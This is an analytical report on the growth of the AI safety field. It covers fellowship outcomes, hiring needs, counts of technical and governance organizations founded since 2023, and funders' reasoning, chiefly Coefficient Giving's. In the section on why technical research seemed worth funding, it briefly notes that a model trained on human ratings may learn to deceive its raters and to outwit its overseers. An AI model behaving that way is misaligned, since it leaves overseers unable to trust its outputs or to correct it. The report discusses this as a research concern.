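MATS reported having 527 alumni when it advertised its autumn 2026 cohort. It also says that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety, but it specified in another announcement that this figure covers only those who finished before 2025. The figure combines technical and policy jobs and leaves out the most recent graduates, who would be the best guide to where people are going now.

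The program's surveys have similar gaps. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 54 percent of respondents had applied for a job since the program and got past the first interview. Among those who gave more details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. A later critique, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, puts that survey's response rate at 46 percent and objects that it had no comparison group. Since 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, many might have entered the field anyway. That matters more to a donor deciding whether to fund MATS than to someone who only wants to know whether alumni went into technical research or governance, but the survey results quoted here don't show that either. Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS warns in its analysis that the sample is heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

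Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programs, drawing on 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. The dataset misses anyone who did not list the fellowship, and Clay used AI tools and quick personal judgments to decide who worked in AI safety.

The dataset's best evidence is on movement between programs. MATS shared 13 people with SPAR, and GovAI shared 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos, a European policy fellowship. MATS and GovAI are the two largest programs in the dataset, but they shared too few people to rank among the ten largest overlaps, the smallest of which was four people. Technical and governance trainees seem to follow largely separate routes, at least through fellowships. About 11 percent of the people in the dataset did another fellowship afterward, so adding up the cohorts of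 different programs would count some people twice.

A person's track doesn't reliably predict their later job. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists one technical fellow who had worked on controlling untrusted models at Redwood Research and was due to work on verification protocols, which would probably count as technical AI governance, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Governance fellows could also move into technical work. In the summer round before GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the partners that proposed projects included UK AISI and FAR.AI, which both employ many technical researchers.

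Clay also estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5 percent, went on to work at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. It is less clear where alumni of governance programs go. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* mentions government, think tanks, AI companies and universities but gives no numbers for each. This report has no comparable figures for Horizon, IAPS or BlueDot, and without Horizon's it has little evidence of how many trainees enter the US government.

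### Vacancies and what employers want

The 80,000 Hours job board would be the natural place to compare technical and policy vacancies, but no dated count from it is available here. Anyone counting them should repeat the count on fixed dates, because a single day's count can mislead. Coefficient Giving was recruiting for its new American AI policy team until early August 2026, but by 15 October its careers page had no open roles, according to Manifund. Anyone counting should also record how many posts each advertisement covers, since some cover several, and sort the posts by the work involved instead of the employer. For instance, Manifund found 15 openings at the OpenAI Foundation, but only two of those most relevant to AI safety were on its AI resilience team.

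Even a careful count would miss many jobs. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the leading AI companies often use engineers they already employ to fill jobs turning safety research into working products. Across the field, employers also rely heavily on recommendations from people who have worked with a candidate. Civil servants who take on AI policy within their departments would be just as hard to count, because they may never apply to a fellowship or answer an advertisement on a specialist job board.

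Hiring surveys provide more information about the kinds of people employers want than about how many they want. For a study published in May 2024, MATS questioned 31 senior staff at organizations hiring for technical safety and sorted the people they wanted into "connectors", who start new lines of research, "iterators", who run experiments within existing ones, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Most employers wanted iterators, but teams of 10 to 30 full-time-equivalent staff most wanted amplifiers. Employers rarely advertised for connectors, who tend to lead their own organizations.

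By late 2025 the main constraint in technical work was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organizations had money and promising applicants but would hire only people who needed little guidance. They expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, although nobody had systematically checked how well the 2024 survey's predictions had held up. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI was doubling, which suggests that hiring was still fast where supervisors were available. No equivalent rates for governance employers are available here, so his figures do not show that demand was growing faster in technical work than in governance.

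In April 2026 Kairos argued that the biggest staffing gap had shifted from researchers to generalists who can run organizations and projects. Kairos and MATS both train people for the field and would probably benefit if funders believed there was a shortage, but both found a need for managers. Adding junior researchers, in either technical research or governance, would not fill that gap quickly.

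The 2025 interviews covered fewer governance employers than technical ones, so their findings about policy jobs are more tentative. The governance employers most often lacked candidates with both policy knowledge and government experience. Many technically strong applicants did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differs from the executive branch. The interviewees thought people learned these things best on the job, and recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of giving them independent policy projects.

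## Counting the organizations founded since 2023

Between the end of 2022 and September 2025, new foundings enlarged the list of technical organizations in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by about 23 percent a year and the list of non-technical organizations, which mostly work on governance, by about 24 percent. People in the field often say that governance organizations have multiplied faster than technical ones since 2023. The paper's overall annual growth rates, 24 percent for technical organizations and about 30 percent for non-technical ones, seem to support them. But those rates cover 2010 to 2025, and the non-technical rate is higher mainly because that list has only one organization in 2010, compared with three on the technical list.

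### Foundings by year

The table counts the rows in McAleese's two lists by founding year, including groups that have since closed.

| Founded | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 13 | 17 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 69 | 45 |

Thirty of the 69 technical organizations (43 percent) and 20 of the 45 non-technical ones (44 percent) were founded in 2023 or later. By this measure, the two groups grew at about the same rate, though the technical group added more organizations.

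The claim is more accurate about the change in pace. Founders started 26 technical organizations in 2020–22 and 30 in the following period, while non-technical foundings rose from 8 to 20. The technical boom was already under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but most of the governance boom came afterward. Someone who began following the field in 2023 would have seen governance groups appear where there had been few, and could easily have concluded that they were overtaking technical ones.

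A commenter thought the technical curve was flattening in 2025, but McAleese replied that the year was incomplete. Scaling the 2025 figures to twelve months gives only about seven technical and three non-technical foundings, still far fewer than in 2024, though very young groups are the hardest to find with a web search. The dataset of grants and events posted in 2026 also has 2024 as the record year, with 24 foundings, compared with seven in 2025. This is probably not independent confirmation, because McAleese's lists also have seven foundings for 2025 and include the new groups that the dataset's compiler names.

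Founding years can be ambiguous. McAleese dates the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between scientists from different countries, to 2023. It began as a project hosted by FAR.AI and had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). METR is also listed under 2023, but its team started work in 2022 within the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. Both groups count as founded since 2023 if organizations are dated from their legal independence, but METR does not if they are dated from their first work.

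The listed years are less consistent for companies. Google DeepMind's safety and governance teams are both listed under 2010, the year the company was founded, whereas Meta's safety team is listed under 2025, the year the team was set up. Some teams are therefore newer than their listed years.

### Nonprofits, companies, universities and governments

McAleese's lists don't give legal form, so the division below is approximate. The nonprofit group includes Apollo Research, which was a nonprofit before 2026, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing.

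| Type | Technical, 2020–22 | Technical, 2023–25 | Non-technical, 2020–22 | Non-technical, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 11 | 18 | 8 | 15 |
| Companies | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| University groups and individuals | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Government bodies | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The number of new nonprofits rose by roughly similar proportions on the technical and non-technical lists. Much of the difference in pace between the lists comes from other types of organization. Governments created five bodies on the non-technical list: UK AISI, its American counterpart, the European AI Office and two Chinese organizations with state backing. UK AISI is also one of the two government bodies on the technical list, so it counts twice.

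By contrast, McAleese found ten university groups that started technical work in 2020–22 but only two that started later. The technical count for recent years is likely too low, because professors probably didn't lose interest as the subject became popular. New research groups usually become visible through their papers, which take time to produce, and readers had already told McAleese that he was missing academics.

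The number of organizations is also a poor guide to the amount of work. The five government bodies employ 100 of the 195 FTEs at non-technical organizations founded since 2023. Most of the new nonprofits are small, with a median of three FTEs on the technical list and five on the non-technical one.

### Adding the groups the lists omit

At least six policy nonprofits founded between 2023 and September 2025 are missing from McAleese's lists. Two of them appear in an early survey, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing research in late September 2023, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was advertising jobs by October. The Center for AI Policy closed in mid-2025 after two years of work, so it also dates from 2023.

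The other three came later. The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024. The Secure AI Project probably started in 2024 or 2025, and was co-sponsoring a California safety bill in 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025, according to its Wikipedia article.

Adding only groups founded since 2023 would automatically raise their share, so a fair correction must also include the older groups that McAleese missed. Four of the American policy groups in the staff recount were founded before 2023: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, the Institute for Law & AI and SeedAI.

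The technical list is also missing several new groups presented by Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations. They include Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and Aintelope, which studies cooperation in biology as a model for alignment. The table adds these two, along with Live Theory and Wiser Human, on the assumption that all four were founded in 2023 or later and count as nonprofits.

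| Step | Technical, new share | Non-technical, new share |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 30 of 69 (43%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Nonprofits only | 18 of 32 (56%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Date MIRI from 2000, not 2024 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Add six new policy groups | 18 of 32 (56%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Add four older policy groups | 18 of 32 (56%) | 20 of 44 (45%) |
| Add four new technical groups | 22 of 36 (61%) | 20 of 44 (45%) |

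The common claim is therefore wrong for nonprofits. The number of technical nonprofits grew from 14 to 36, a factor of 2.6, while the number of governance nonprofits grew from 24 to 44, a factor of 1.8. The share of technical nonprofits founded since 2023, 61 percent, is probably somewhat too high because the technical correction adds no older groups. Even without that correction, the share is higher for technical nonprofits than for governance nonprofits.

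Counting evaluators as governance organizations narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With METR and Apollo reclassified, 59 percent of technical nonprofits and 48 percent of governance nonprofits were founded since 2023. In the uncorrected lists of all organization types, the same change makes the share of new organizations higher in governance (47 percent) than in technical research (42 percent). People who repeat the claim may be counting METR, Apollo and the government institutes as governance.

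### What kinds of governance body appeared

Most of the early Washington newcomers were think tanks or advocacy groups, and they relied on different donors. IAPS is a think tank that does long research projects and writes quick briefings when officials need them. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit associated with effective altruism, announced in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it had launched IAPS. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance, according to Matsakis. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a further $2,916,898 for the new institute's salaries and other running costs.

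Eric Gastfriend, a health technology entrepreneur, co-founded ARI to become a major influence on AI policy, and told Matsakis that he was paying for all of it himself. Good Ventures later gave it a grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The AI Policy Institute, which publishes polls on AI, launched in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Matsakis described most of the new groups as linked to effective altruism, and both Gastfriend and the AI Policy Institute's founder had organized student groups in that movement. Their organizations still started with different funders, and a table based on Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants would omit that initial funding.

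Protest groups are a separate type. Pause AI, founded in 2023, organizes demonstrations and lobbies governments. SFF has reportedly helped fund it.

Other new organizations want to set rules for companies or check whether companies follow them. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, founded in 2024, received the Future of Life Institute's largest grant of 2025. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, started AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

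Watchdogs try to expose what companies do wrong. The Alliance for Secure AI launched with a six-figure advertising campaign that used different messages for different political audiences. It has since criticized Meta and OpenAI over harms to children. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded in 2024, supports insiders who report problems. Its funders include the parent foundation of the GTR AI Safety Fund.

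The count leaves out most placement programs, which put people into policy jobs. McAleese doesn't list Horizon, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy and places fellows in the American government, or Talos, which does similar work in Europe.

The newer governance nonprofits are more likely to campaign. McAleese labels 6 of the 15 founded since 2023 as "advocacy", compared with 3 of the 19 older ones. Researchers still outnumbered advocates in American AI governance in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy's executive director used public websites and LinkedIn to count 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates. He did not publish the list of names, and he was arguing at the time that donors should pay for more advocacy. He also left out his own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs.

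### The technical wave

Nearly half of the new technical organizations work in three specialties that had few dedicated groups before 2023. The categories are McAleese's.

| Category | Founded before 2023 | Founded since 2023 | FTEs at the new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | 7 | 65 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| AI security | 1 | 4 | 18 |

These 14 groups have 183 of the 243 FTEs at technical organizations founded since 2023. The evaluators (METR, Apollo and UK AISI) were all founded in 2023, and six of the seven interpretability groups were founded in 2024. The other 16 organizations work on various topics, such as controlling untrusted models and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealized agents), and the largest has ten FTEs.

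Founders of technical groups can raise money from investors as well as donors. Six of the eight new companies on the technical list sell, or hope to sell, interpretability or security products. They include Goodfire and Gray Swan AI, which have each raised at least $40 million. The non-technical list has no new companies. Few investors would expect a profit from a think tank, so its founder has to persuade a foundation, a government or a rich individual to fund it. Few foundations pay for such work, and if they decline, the founder may have no other source of money.

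### Closures and changes of mission

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require licenses and independent audits for the most powerful AI systems. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, publicly endorsed about a dozen bills and drafted its own model legislation. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the center's last newsletter, that the center was shutting down for lack of funding, although new donations might still revive it.

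A former employee gave a more mixed account, saying that the center had hired too quickly, that some staff were badly matched to their jobs, and that disagreements over strategy contributed to the early departure of two members of the founding team. The employee also thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. SFF had previously supported the center.

The three closures on McAleese's technical list are all from 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group founded in 2005, shut in April. A New York University group led by Sam Bowman, founded in 2022, also closed. The third is MIRI's technical program. MIRI's communications and policy work has its own entry dated 2024, so a simple tally would show one technical closure and one governance founding, although both entries reflect a change of mission at an organization more than 20 years old. MIRI's technical program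 had an estimated ten FTEs, and its policy work has five.

The list shows no closures by September 2025 among the 30 technical organizations founded since 2023. The non-technical list has no column for closures, so the same check can't be made for governance. The Center for AI Policy opened and closed between McAleese's two counts and appears in neither. The dataset posted in 2026 records three closures and 11 changes of focus across the field's history. These 14 entries include the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after OpenAI announced it. The Center for AI Policy is not among the three closures.

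Lists compiled from groups that exist today are bound to miss some that have closed. They therefore overstate the share of groups founded recently, because groups that started in 2018 or 2021 have had longer to close. This bias affects the counts for both technical research and governance, but probably governance more, because McAleese recorded some technical closures.

### New organizations in 2026

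Resolution, the largest new organization of 2026, does technical research. *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (Pirate Wires, 2026) reports that it started in June under the name Sequent. Its goal is to find principled reasons to trust an AI system before anyone builds one more capable than people. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate much of the research. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, compared with the 95 that McAleese estimates for all 15 governance nonprofits founded since 2023.

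Resolution's founding team comes from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a technical nonprofit founded in 2023, so it would be wrong to count Resolution as a net addition of 80 people, even if it reaches that size. Its growth also shouldn't be treated as typical of new organizations. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, confirmed the $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

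Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians is also technical. Coefficient Giving approved the institute's initial grant 12 days after first discussing it. The governance organizations include AVERI and Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January. Humans in Control is a grassroots group that wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 American election and ultimately seeks an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. These four organizations are examples, and nobody appears to have published a full list of the year's new organizations. A count by itself could be misleading, since it would include two technical and two governance organizations, while Resolution's grant alone could pay for dozens of small policy groups.

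Coefficient Giving is trying to increase the number of founders. In an earlier appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it said that most activities that could help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received few promising applications. Its examples included information security and policy work in neglected countries. Resolution's founders have also said that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams makes it harder to spend new money, and acknowledged that their own recruiting might worsen the shortage.

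In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations. Besides inviting proposals, it uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for referring successful founders, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the project offers three levels of funding:

| Level | Amount | Purpose and period |
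|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | Test an idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million–$20 million | Launch and expand an organization over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Set up an organization with an exceptional team, or expand a proven one |

Founders can apply to Coefficient Giving for pre-seed money before they have a legal entity. It prefers nonprofits but will consider public benefit corporations. Promising applicants submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly afterward.

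Tailwind could produce either technical or governance organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have certification authorities, trial regulators and independent auditors. Most of these comparisons suggest governance organizations. But the backgrounds the page lists as especially desirable in founders include machine learning research, secure hardware and software, and auditing, and do not include law or government experience. Tailwind therefore seems most likely to produce evaluators, auditors and builders of verification tools, which would fall on the disputed boundary between technical work and governance. Policy founders may have another route through Coefficient Giving's new American policy team.

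Tailwind has had no visible effect on the founding counts yet. Coefficient Giving calls it a first attempt, says it doesn't know how many people will apply, and names no organization that has come out of it. Some successful applicants may never add to the count, because Coefficient Giving encourages people to consider starting a team inside an existing organization instead. Others may spend up to 18 months on pre-seed money before launching, so their organizations might first appear in a list for 2027 or 2028.

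## Coefficient Giving's stated reasons

In posts and comments, Coefficient Giving and its staff have explained why it funds both technical research and governance work, and why its giving rose or fell at particular times. It does not appear to have published a target ratio of technical to governance funding, or a comparison of the importance, tractability and neglectedness of the two.

The split in Coefficient Giving's grants probably results from separate decisions by its technical and governance teams. In 2025 the technical team said it could spend well over its planned $40 million if it received enough good applications, while the governance team was hiring people to help distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. As far as outsiders can tell, neither amount depended on the other, though the leadership may set internal budgets for each team.

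### Experts and ideas in the early policy grants

In an early grant, Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, $400,000 over two years to run seminars on AI policy. On the grant page, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*, Open Philanthropy said the seminars could inform decisions in Washington and help identify and empower influential experts, which it called a key part of its strategy for AI policy grants.

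That strategy favors think tanks, fellowships and seminars over campaigns for a particular law. The founding grant to CSET and the later grants to GovAI and RAND fit this pattern. The strategy helps explain which governance groups the funder chose, but not why governance as a whole received more or less than technical research.

### Too few people to assess technical grants

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical research. She had started making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX funding, most of them academics. Renewals and referrals then took up much of her time. She held off on a public call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications.

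Cotra said that the funder wanted to spend more on AI safety and that its governance and fieldbuilding teams were also short of staff. She said the shortage was worst for technical proposals, which suggests that it lowered technical research's share of the funding as well as the total.

She was also cautious about new organizations. In Open Philanthropy's experience, funding them often led to complications that academic and career grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced, so it set a higher bar for start-up funding. Senior staff had not had time to work out a general policy, so each such proposal took up more of their limited time.

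Favaloro, another technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gave a similar explanation shortly before the 2025 call for proposals. He was replying to a critic who thought the funder had given technical safety surprisingly little support and perhaps had only one full-time grantmaker for it. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers, due partly to the difficulty of hiring suitable people, had held technical funding back too much for a year or two. He also attributed the limited funding to a shortage of excellent projects ready for a grant, which had surprised the funder when it looked for what it was missing.

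The later figures fit a shortage of staff better than a shortage of projects. Technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after Favaloro set up a new team. If the 2025 call cost the planned $40 million, it accounts for only a little over a third of the increase. Some of the rest went to existing grantees such as FAR.AI. Good projects may have looked scarce in 2024 partly because nobody had time to ask existing grantees what they could do with more money. But the figures don't show which explanation is right, because the field was growing at about the same time as the funder was hiring grantmakers and inviting proposals.

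### Why technical research seemed worth funding

Coefficient Giving made its fullest case for technical research in the 2025 call. It thought AI agents might be able to do most of the tasks that knowledge workers do today within a few years, and pointed out that developers had not yet built models that reliably follow their safety specifications. Experiments on current models could help people keep such agents under control.

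The funder also wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. Many current methods probably won't, because they rely on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers. For example, a developer who trains a model on human ratings may end up rewarding it for deceiving the raters. Solving this would require more basic theory, which can take years or decades to produce anything usable. The funder therefore hedged in its call by seeking both technical research that might be useful soon and technical research that might take much longer.

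The shortage of grantmakers may also have influenced which technical research received money, as well as how much. Coefficient Giving said its list of 21 research areas was biased toward those its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important ones. It set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems.

Only two of the 21 areas were under "Trust from first principles", which covers theoretical grounds for trusting a system that nobody fully understands. Resolution, which in 2026 received the funder's largest AI safety grant, has a similar aim. The funder had said its priorities would probably change, and in this case they seem to have changed considerably within about a year.

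The governance call that closed in January 2026 was partly a response to the same threat as the technical call. According to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the funder was concerned about risks including misaligned AI permanently disempowering humanity or causing its extinction. Believing in that threat therefore does not by itself favor either technical research or governance.

### Short timelines and new donors

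In its annual letter for 2025, written in March 2026, Coefficient Giving said it planned to increase its giving substantially again and prepare for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and the AI boom seemed likely to create new donors. The organization was also finding more good opportunities, partly because of its earlier hiring.

In September, Coefficient Giving announced how fast it was scaling up and gave two reasons for urgency. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, because of rapid technical progress, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience using the systems. The organization also expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted the field to be ready for it. Because grantees need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving considered money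 they received now worth more than money they received in two years.

Short timelines to transformative AI don't clearly favor technical research or governance. They make slow theoretical work less likely to be finished in time, but passing and enforcing a law can also take years. In 2025, Claire Zabel, who previously led the fieldbuilding team, started a team to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams are organized by subject and plan for a range of arrival dates. The head of grantmaking thought most of the work would be worth doing even if AI progress took longer.

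The large technical grants of 2026 are consistent with hedging. Redwood's safeguards could be useful soon, while Resolution's theory may take longer.

The expected donations could be very large. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated those pledges at about $38 billion, using the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps its value and that the founders keep their promises. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

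Coefficient Giving made the same argument about future donors when it increased its funding for global health. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures were spending faster partly to create opportunities that later donors could expand. Since $2 billion of the $3.5 billion is for malaria, the argument is about when to give and can't explain how Coefficient Giving divides money between AI labs and think tanks.

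Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main thing preventing it from doing more, so it has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It also encourages strong grantees to ask for larger budgets, including for computing power and higher salaries.

These changes probably favor technical work in dollar terms. The grant to Resolution is 40 times the largest grant that the last governance call described as typical. A grantmaker with limited time can therefore commit far more money by funding one large laboratory than by funding many policy groups. The shortage of grantmakers, which limited technical spending in 2023, may now be helping to increase it. This would be a side effect rather than a goal, since Coefficient Giving says it puts impact ahead of moving money and expects to keep refusing many good proposals.

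### Policy work and Caleb Watney

In Forbes India's *Change agents*, published after mid-November 2025, Cari Tuna argued for governance by comparing AI with nuclear power. She argued that early accidents led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented those accidents and left more room for innovation. She also thought that managing AI's risks would require coordination across companies and countries, which no laboratory can provide by improving its own models.

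Staffing also affected the policy side. When Coefficient Giving announced Caleb Watney's appointment, it said Luke Muehlhauser had helped recruit him to take over Muehlhauser's work on American AI policy. Coefficient Giving had been an early supporter of Watney's think tank, the Institute for Progress, and praised his record there, his knowledge of policymaking and his ability to spot promising people and projects.

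Watney said that handling AI well would require capable institutions, many of which do not exist yet. He wanted philanthropy to help build them, and to make sure that well-vetted policy ideas were ready and thoughtful people were present to debate them. His reasoning resembles that behind the Wilson Center seminars, but his approach involves far more money and a readiness to create organizations. He gave no figure for how much American policy work should receive compared with technical research.

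Coefficient Giving could in principle use neglectedness to make such a comparison, as its leaders do elsewhere. According to The Next Web, when the news outlet Semafor asked Berger why the funder did not support more work in the United States, he replied that the area was already comparatively well served. He was talking about its giving as a whole. Applying the same test within AI safety would require an estimate of what other donors give to technical research and to governance, and Coefficient Giving has not published one.

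### Groups that its money does not suit

Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety needs more funders, and it is looking for donors who give more than $250,000 a year. In October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists, according to Manifund. Other donors matter most to groups that can't easily take Coefficient Giving's money or don't want to.

Some political groups are in that position. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* that wealthy donors had covered most of the obvious AI safety projects, but that some partisan organizations, and especially candidates, could not accept certain kinds of institutional money and needed small donors. These restrictions limit which governance work the funder can pay for, even when it thinks the work is valuable, and few technical laboratories face them.

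Some organizations may also choose not to take the funder's money. One of the funder's critics said that METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of possible conflicts of interest, and that other donors therefore had to cover much of its budget. Evaluators may value independence from a funder with ties to AI companies more than a larger grant.

Good Ventures has also chosen to stay out of some areas. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it was withdrawing from several causes. Critics said that the change went further than the announcement suggested, and that organizations associated with those causes could lose funding for their other work.

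Moskovitz has since started giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons, which Coefficient Giving doesn't run, so counting only Coefficient Giving's grants misses part of his giving. Manifund lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the evaluators for the first Lightcone Commons round. Critics had said the institute could not get Open Philanthropy's support. Moskovitz's money can therefore now reach projects that Coefficient Giving's staff would not recommend.

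### Giving away shares in AI companies

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would by default donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. It invests in such companies because some important safety work happens at for-profit companies, and because investing can return to philanthropy part of the value it helps create. The Against Malaria Foundation says in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive the shares immediately.

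Without such a rule, a policy grant could affect the value of the funder's own investments. For example, a safety company the funder had invested in might earn more if the government required the tests it sells, and critics could then say the funder had paid for research on that requirement to make money. Interpretability grants can raise similar questions, but the conflict is most obvious when the grantee advises lawmakers.

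The separation is strong but not complete. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $2 billion to malaria for 2027 and 2028, and valuable shares could pay for work that the two organizations would otherwise fund themselves. This gives them an interest in the shares' value, though a much weaker one than if they owned the shares. The policy is also only a "default", which leaves room for exceptions.

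Moskovitz's older investment in Anthropic attracted more attention. He took part in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million by that November, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to return any large gains to philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still increase the money available for their giving. They also gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 but own no stake in OpenAI.

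Neither step affects personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Some critics think such relationships influence decisions more than money does.

### Critics of its policy grants

Open Philanthropy's staff largely accepted the complaint that it had neglected technical research, as Favaloro's reply shows. The funder has agreed less with critics of its approach to policy. In 2024 several people in the AI safety community argued that its ties to Anthropic and fear of bad publicity made it reluctant to support anyone trying to stop or slow the leading AI companies. One said that it had discouraged people from explaining extreme risks to policymakers because it thought they were too inexperienced. The same critic thought it had steered too many people toward evaluations and companies' voluntary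 safety policies because it trusted the companies too much.

Much of this criticism rests on private conversations and personal impressions. The critic who described the discouragement thought it had eased over time and accepted that keeping some people out of policy work might have prevented harm. Another participant attributed the short list of technical grantees to the field being small and having few projects worth funding.

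In 2024 one of the critics suspected, with considerable uncertainty, that even Redwood could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Two years later, the funder made one of its largest commitments to Redwood. This shows that the list of groups it would support was not fixed, but Redwood is a technical laboratory, so its grant is weak evidence of whether the funder would support advocacy.

The known policy grants partly support the critics. The largest have gone to research institutes, including CSET and RAND. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for licensing, closed for lack of money. But Good Ventures has funded the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz's grants have paid for some lobbying. Public records don't fully show how much advocacy Coefficient Giving supports, because it sometimes does not disclose grants on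 contentious political issues.

Some critics also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy groups right of center. Watney's appointment is modest evidence against a strict rule, since he worked at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favor free markets. But hiring him doesn't show which groups will receive grants, and his team is too new to have a public record.

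Conservative critics have argued that the funder had too much influence on policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes that case about the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised the Biden White House on AI, replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring AI experts into government. The two criticisms are compatible, because a funder can avoid public campaigns and still gain influence by supporting experts whom officials consult or hire, as Open Philanthropy said it hoped to do with the Wilson Center seminars.

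## Other funders' stated reasons

Among the large funders other than Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn comes closest to stating a preference between technical research and governance. Most of the others name the subjects, regions or types of applicant they support but do not explain why they favor one kind of work.

A funder may favor governance because it thinks governance does more to reduce risk, or because it thinks other donors already pay for enough technical research. The grants may look the same in either case, but if those other donors left, only the funder that was filling a gap would move money to technical research. A donor who copied that funder's grants without knowing the reason for them could give too much to governance.

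### Tallinn's priorities

Many of Tallinn's published priorities, as Manifund summarizes them, are restrictions on AI, such as data center certification, speed limits, liability laws, labeling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to set examples of good uses of AI. Under that heading he lists AI that assists human intelligence, healthcare technology, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI systems, and controls built into hardware.

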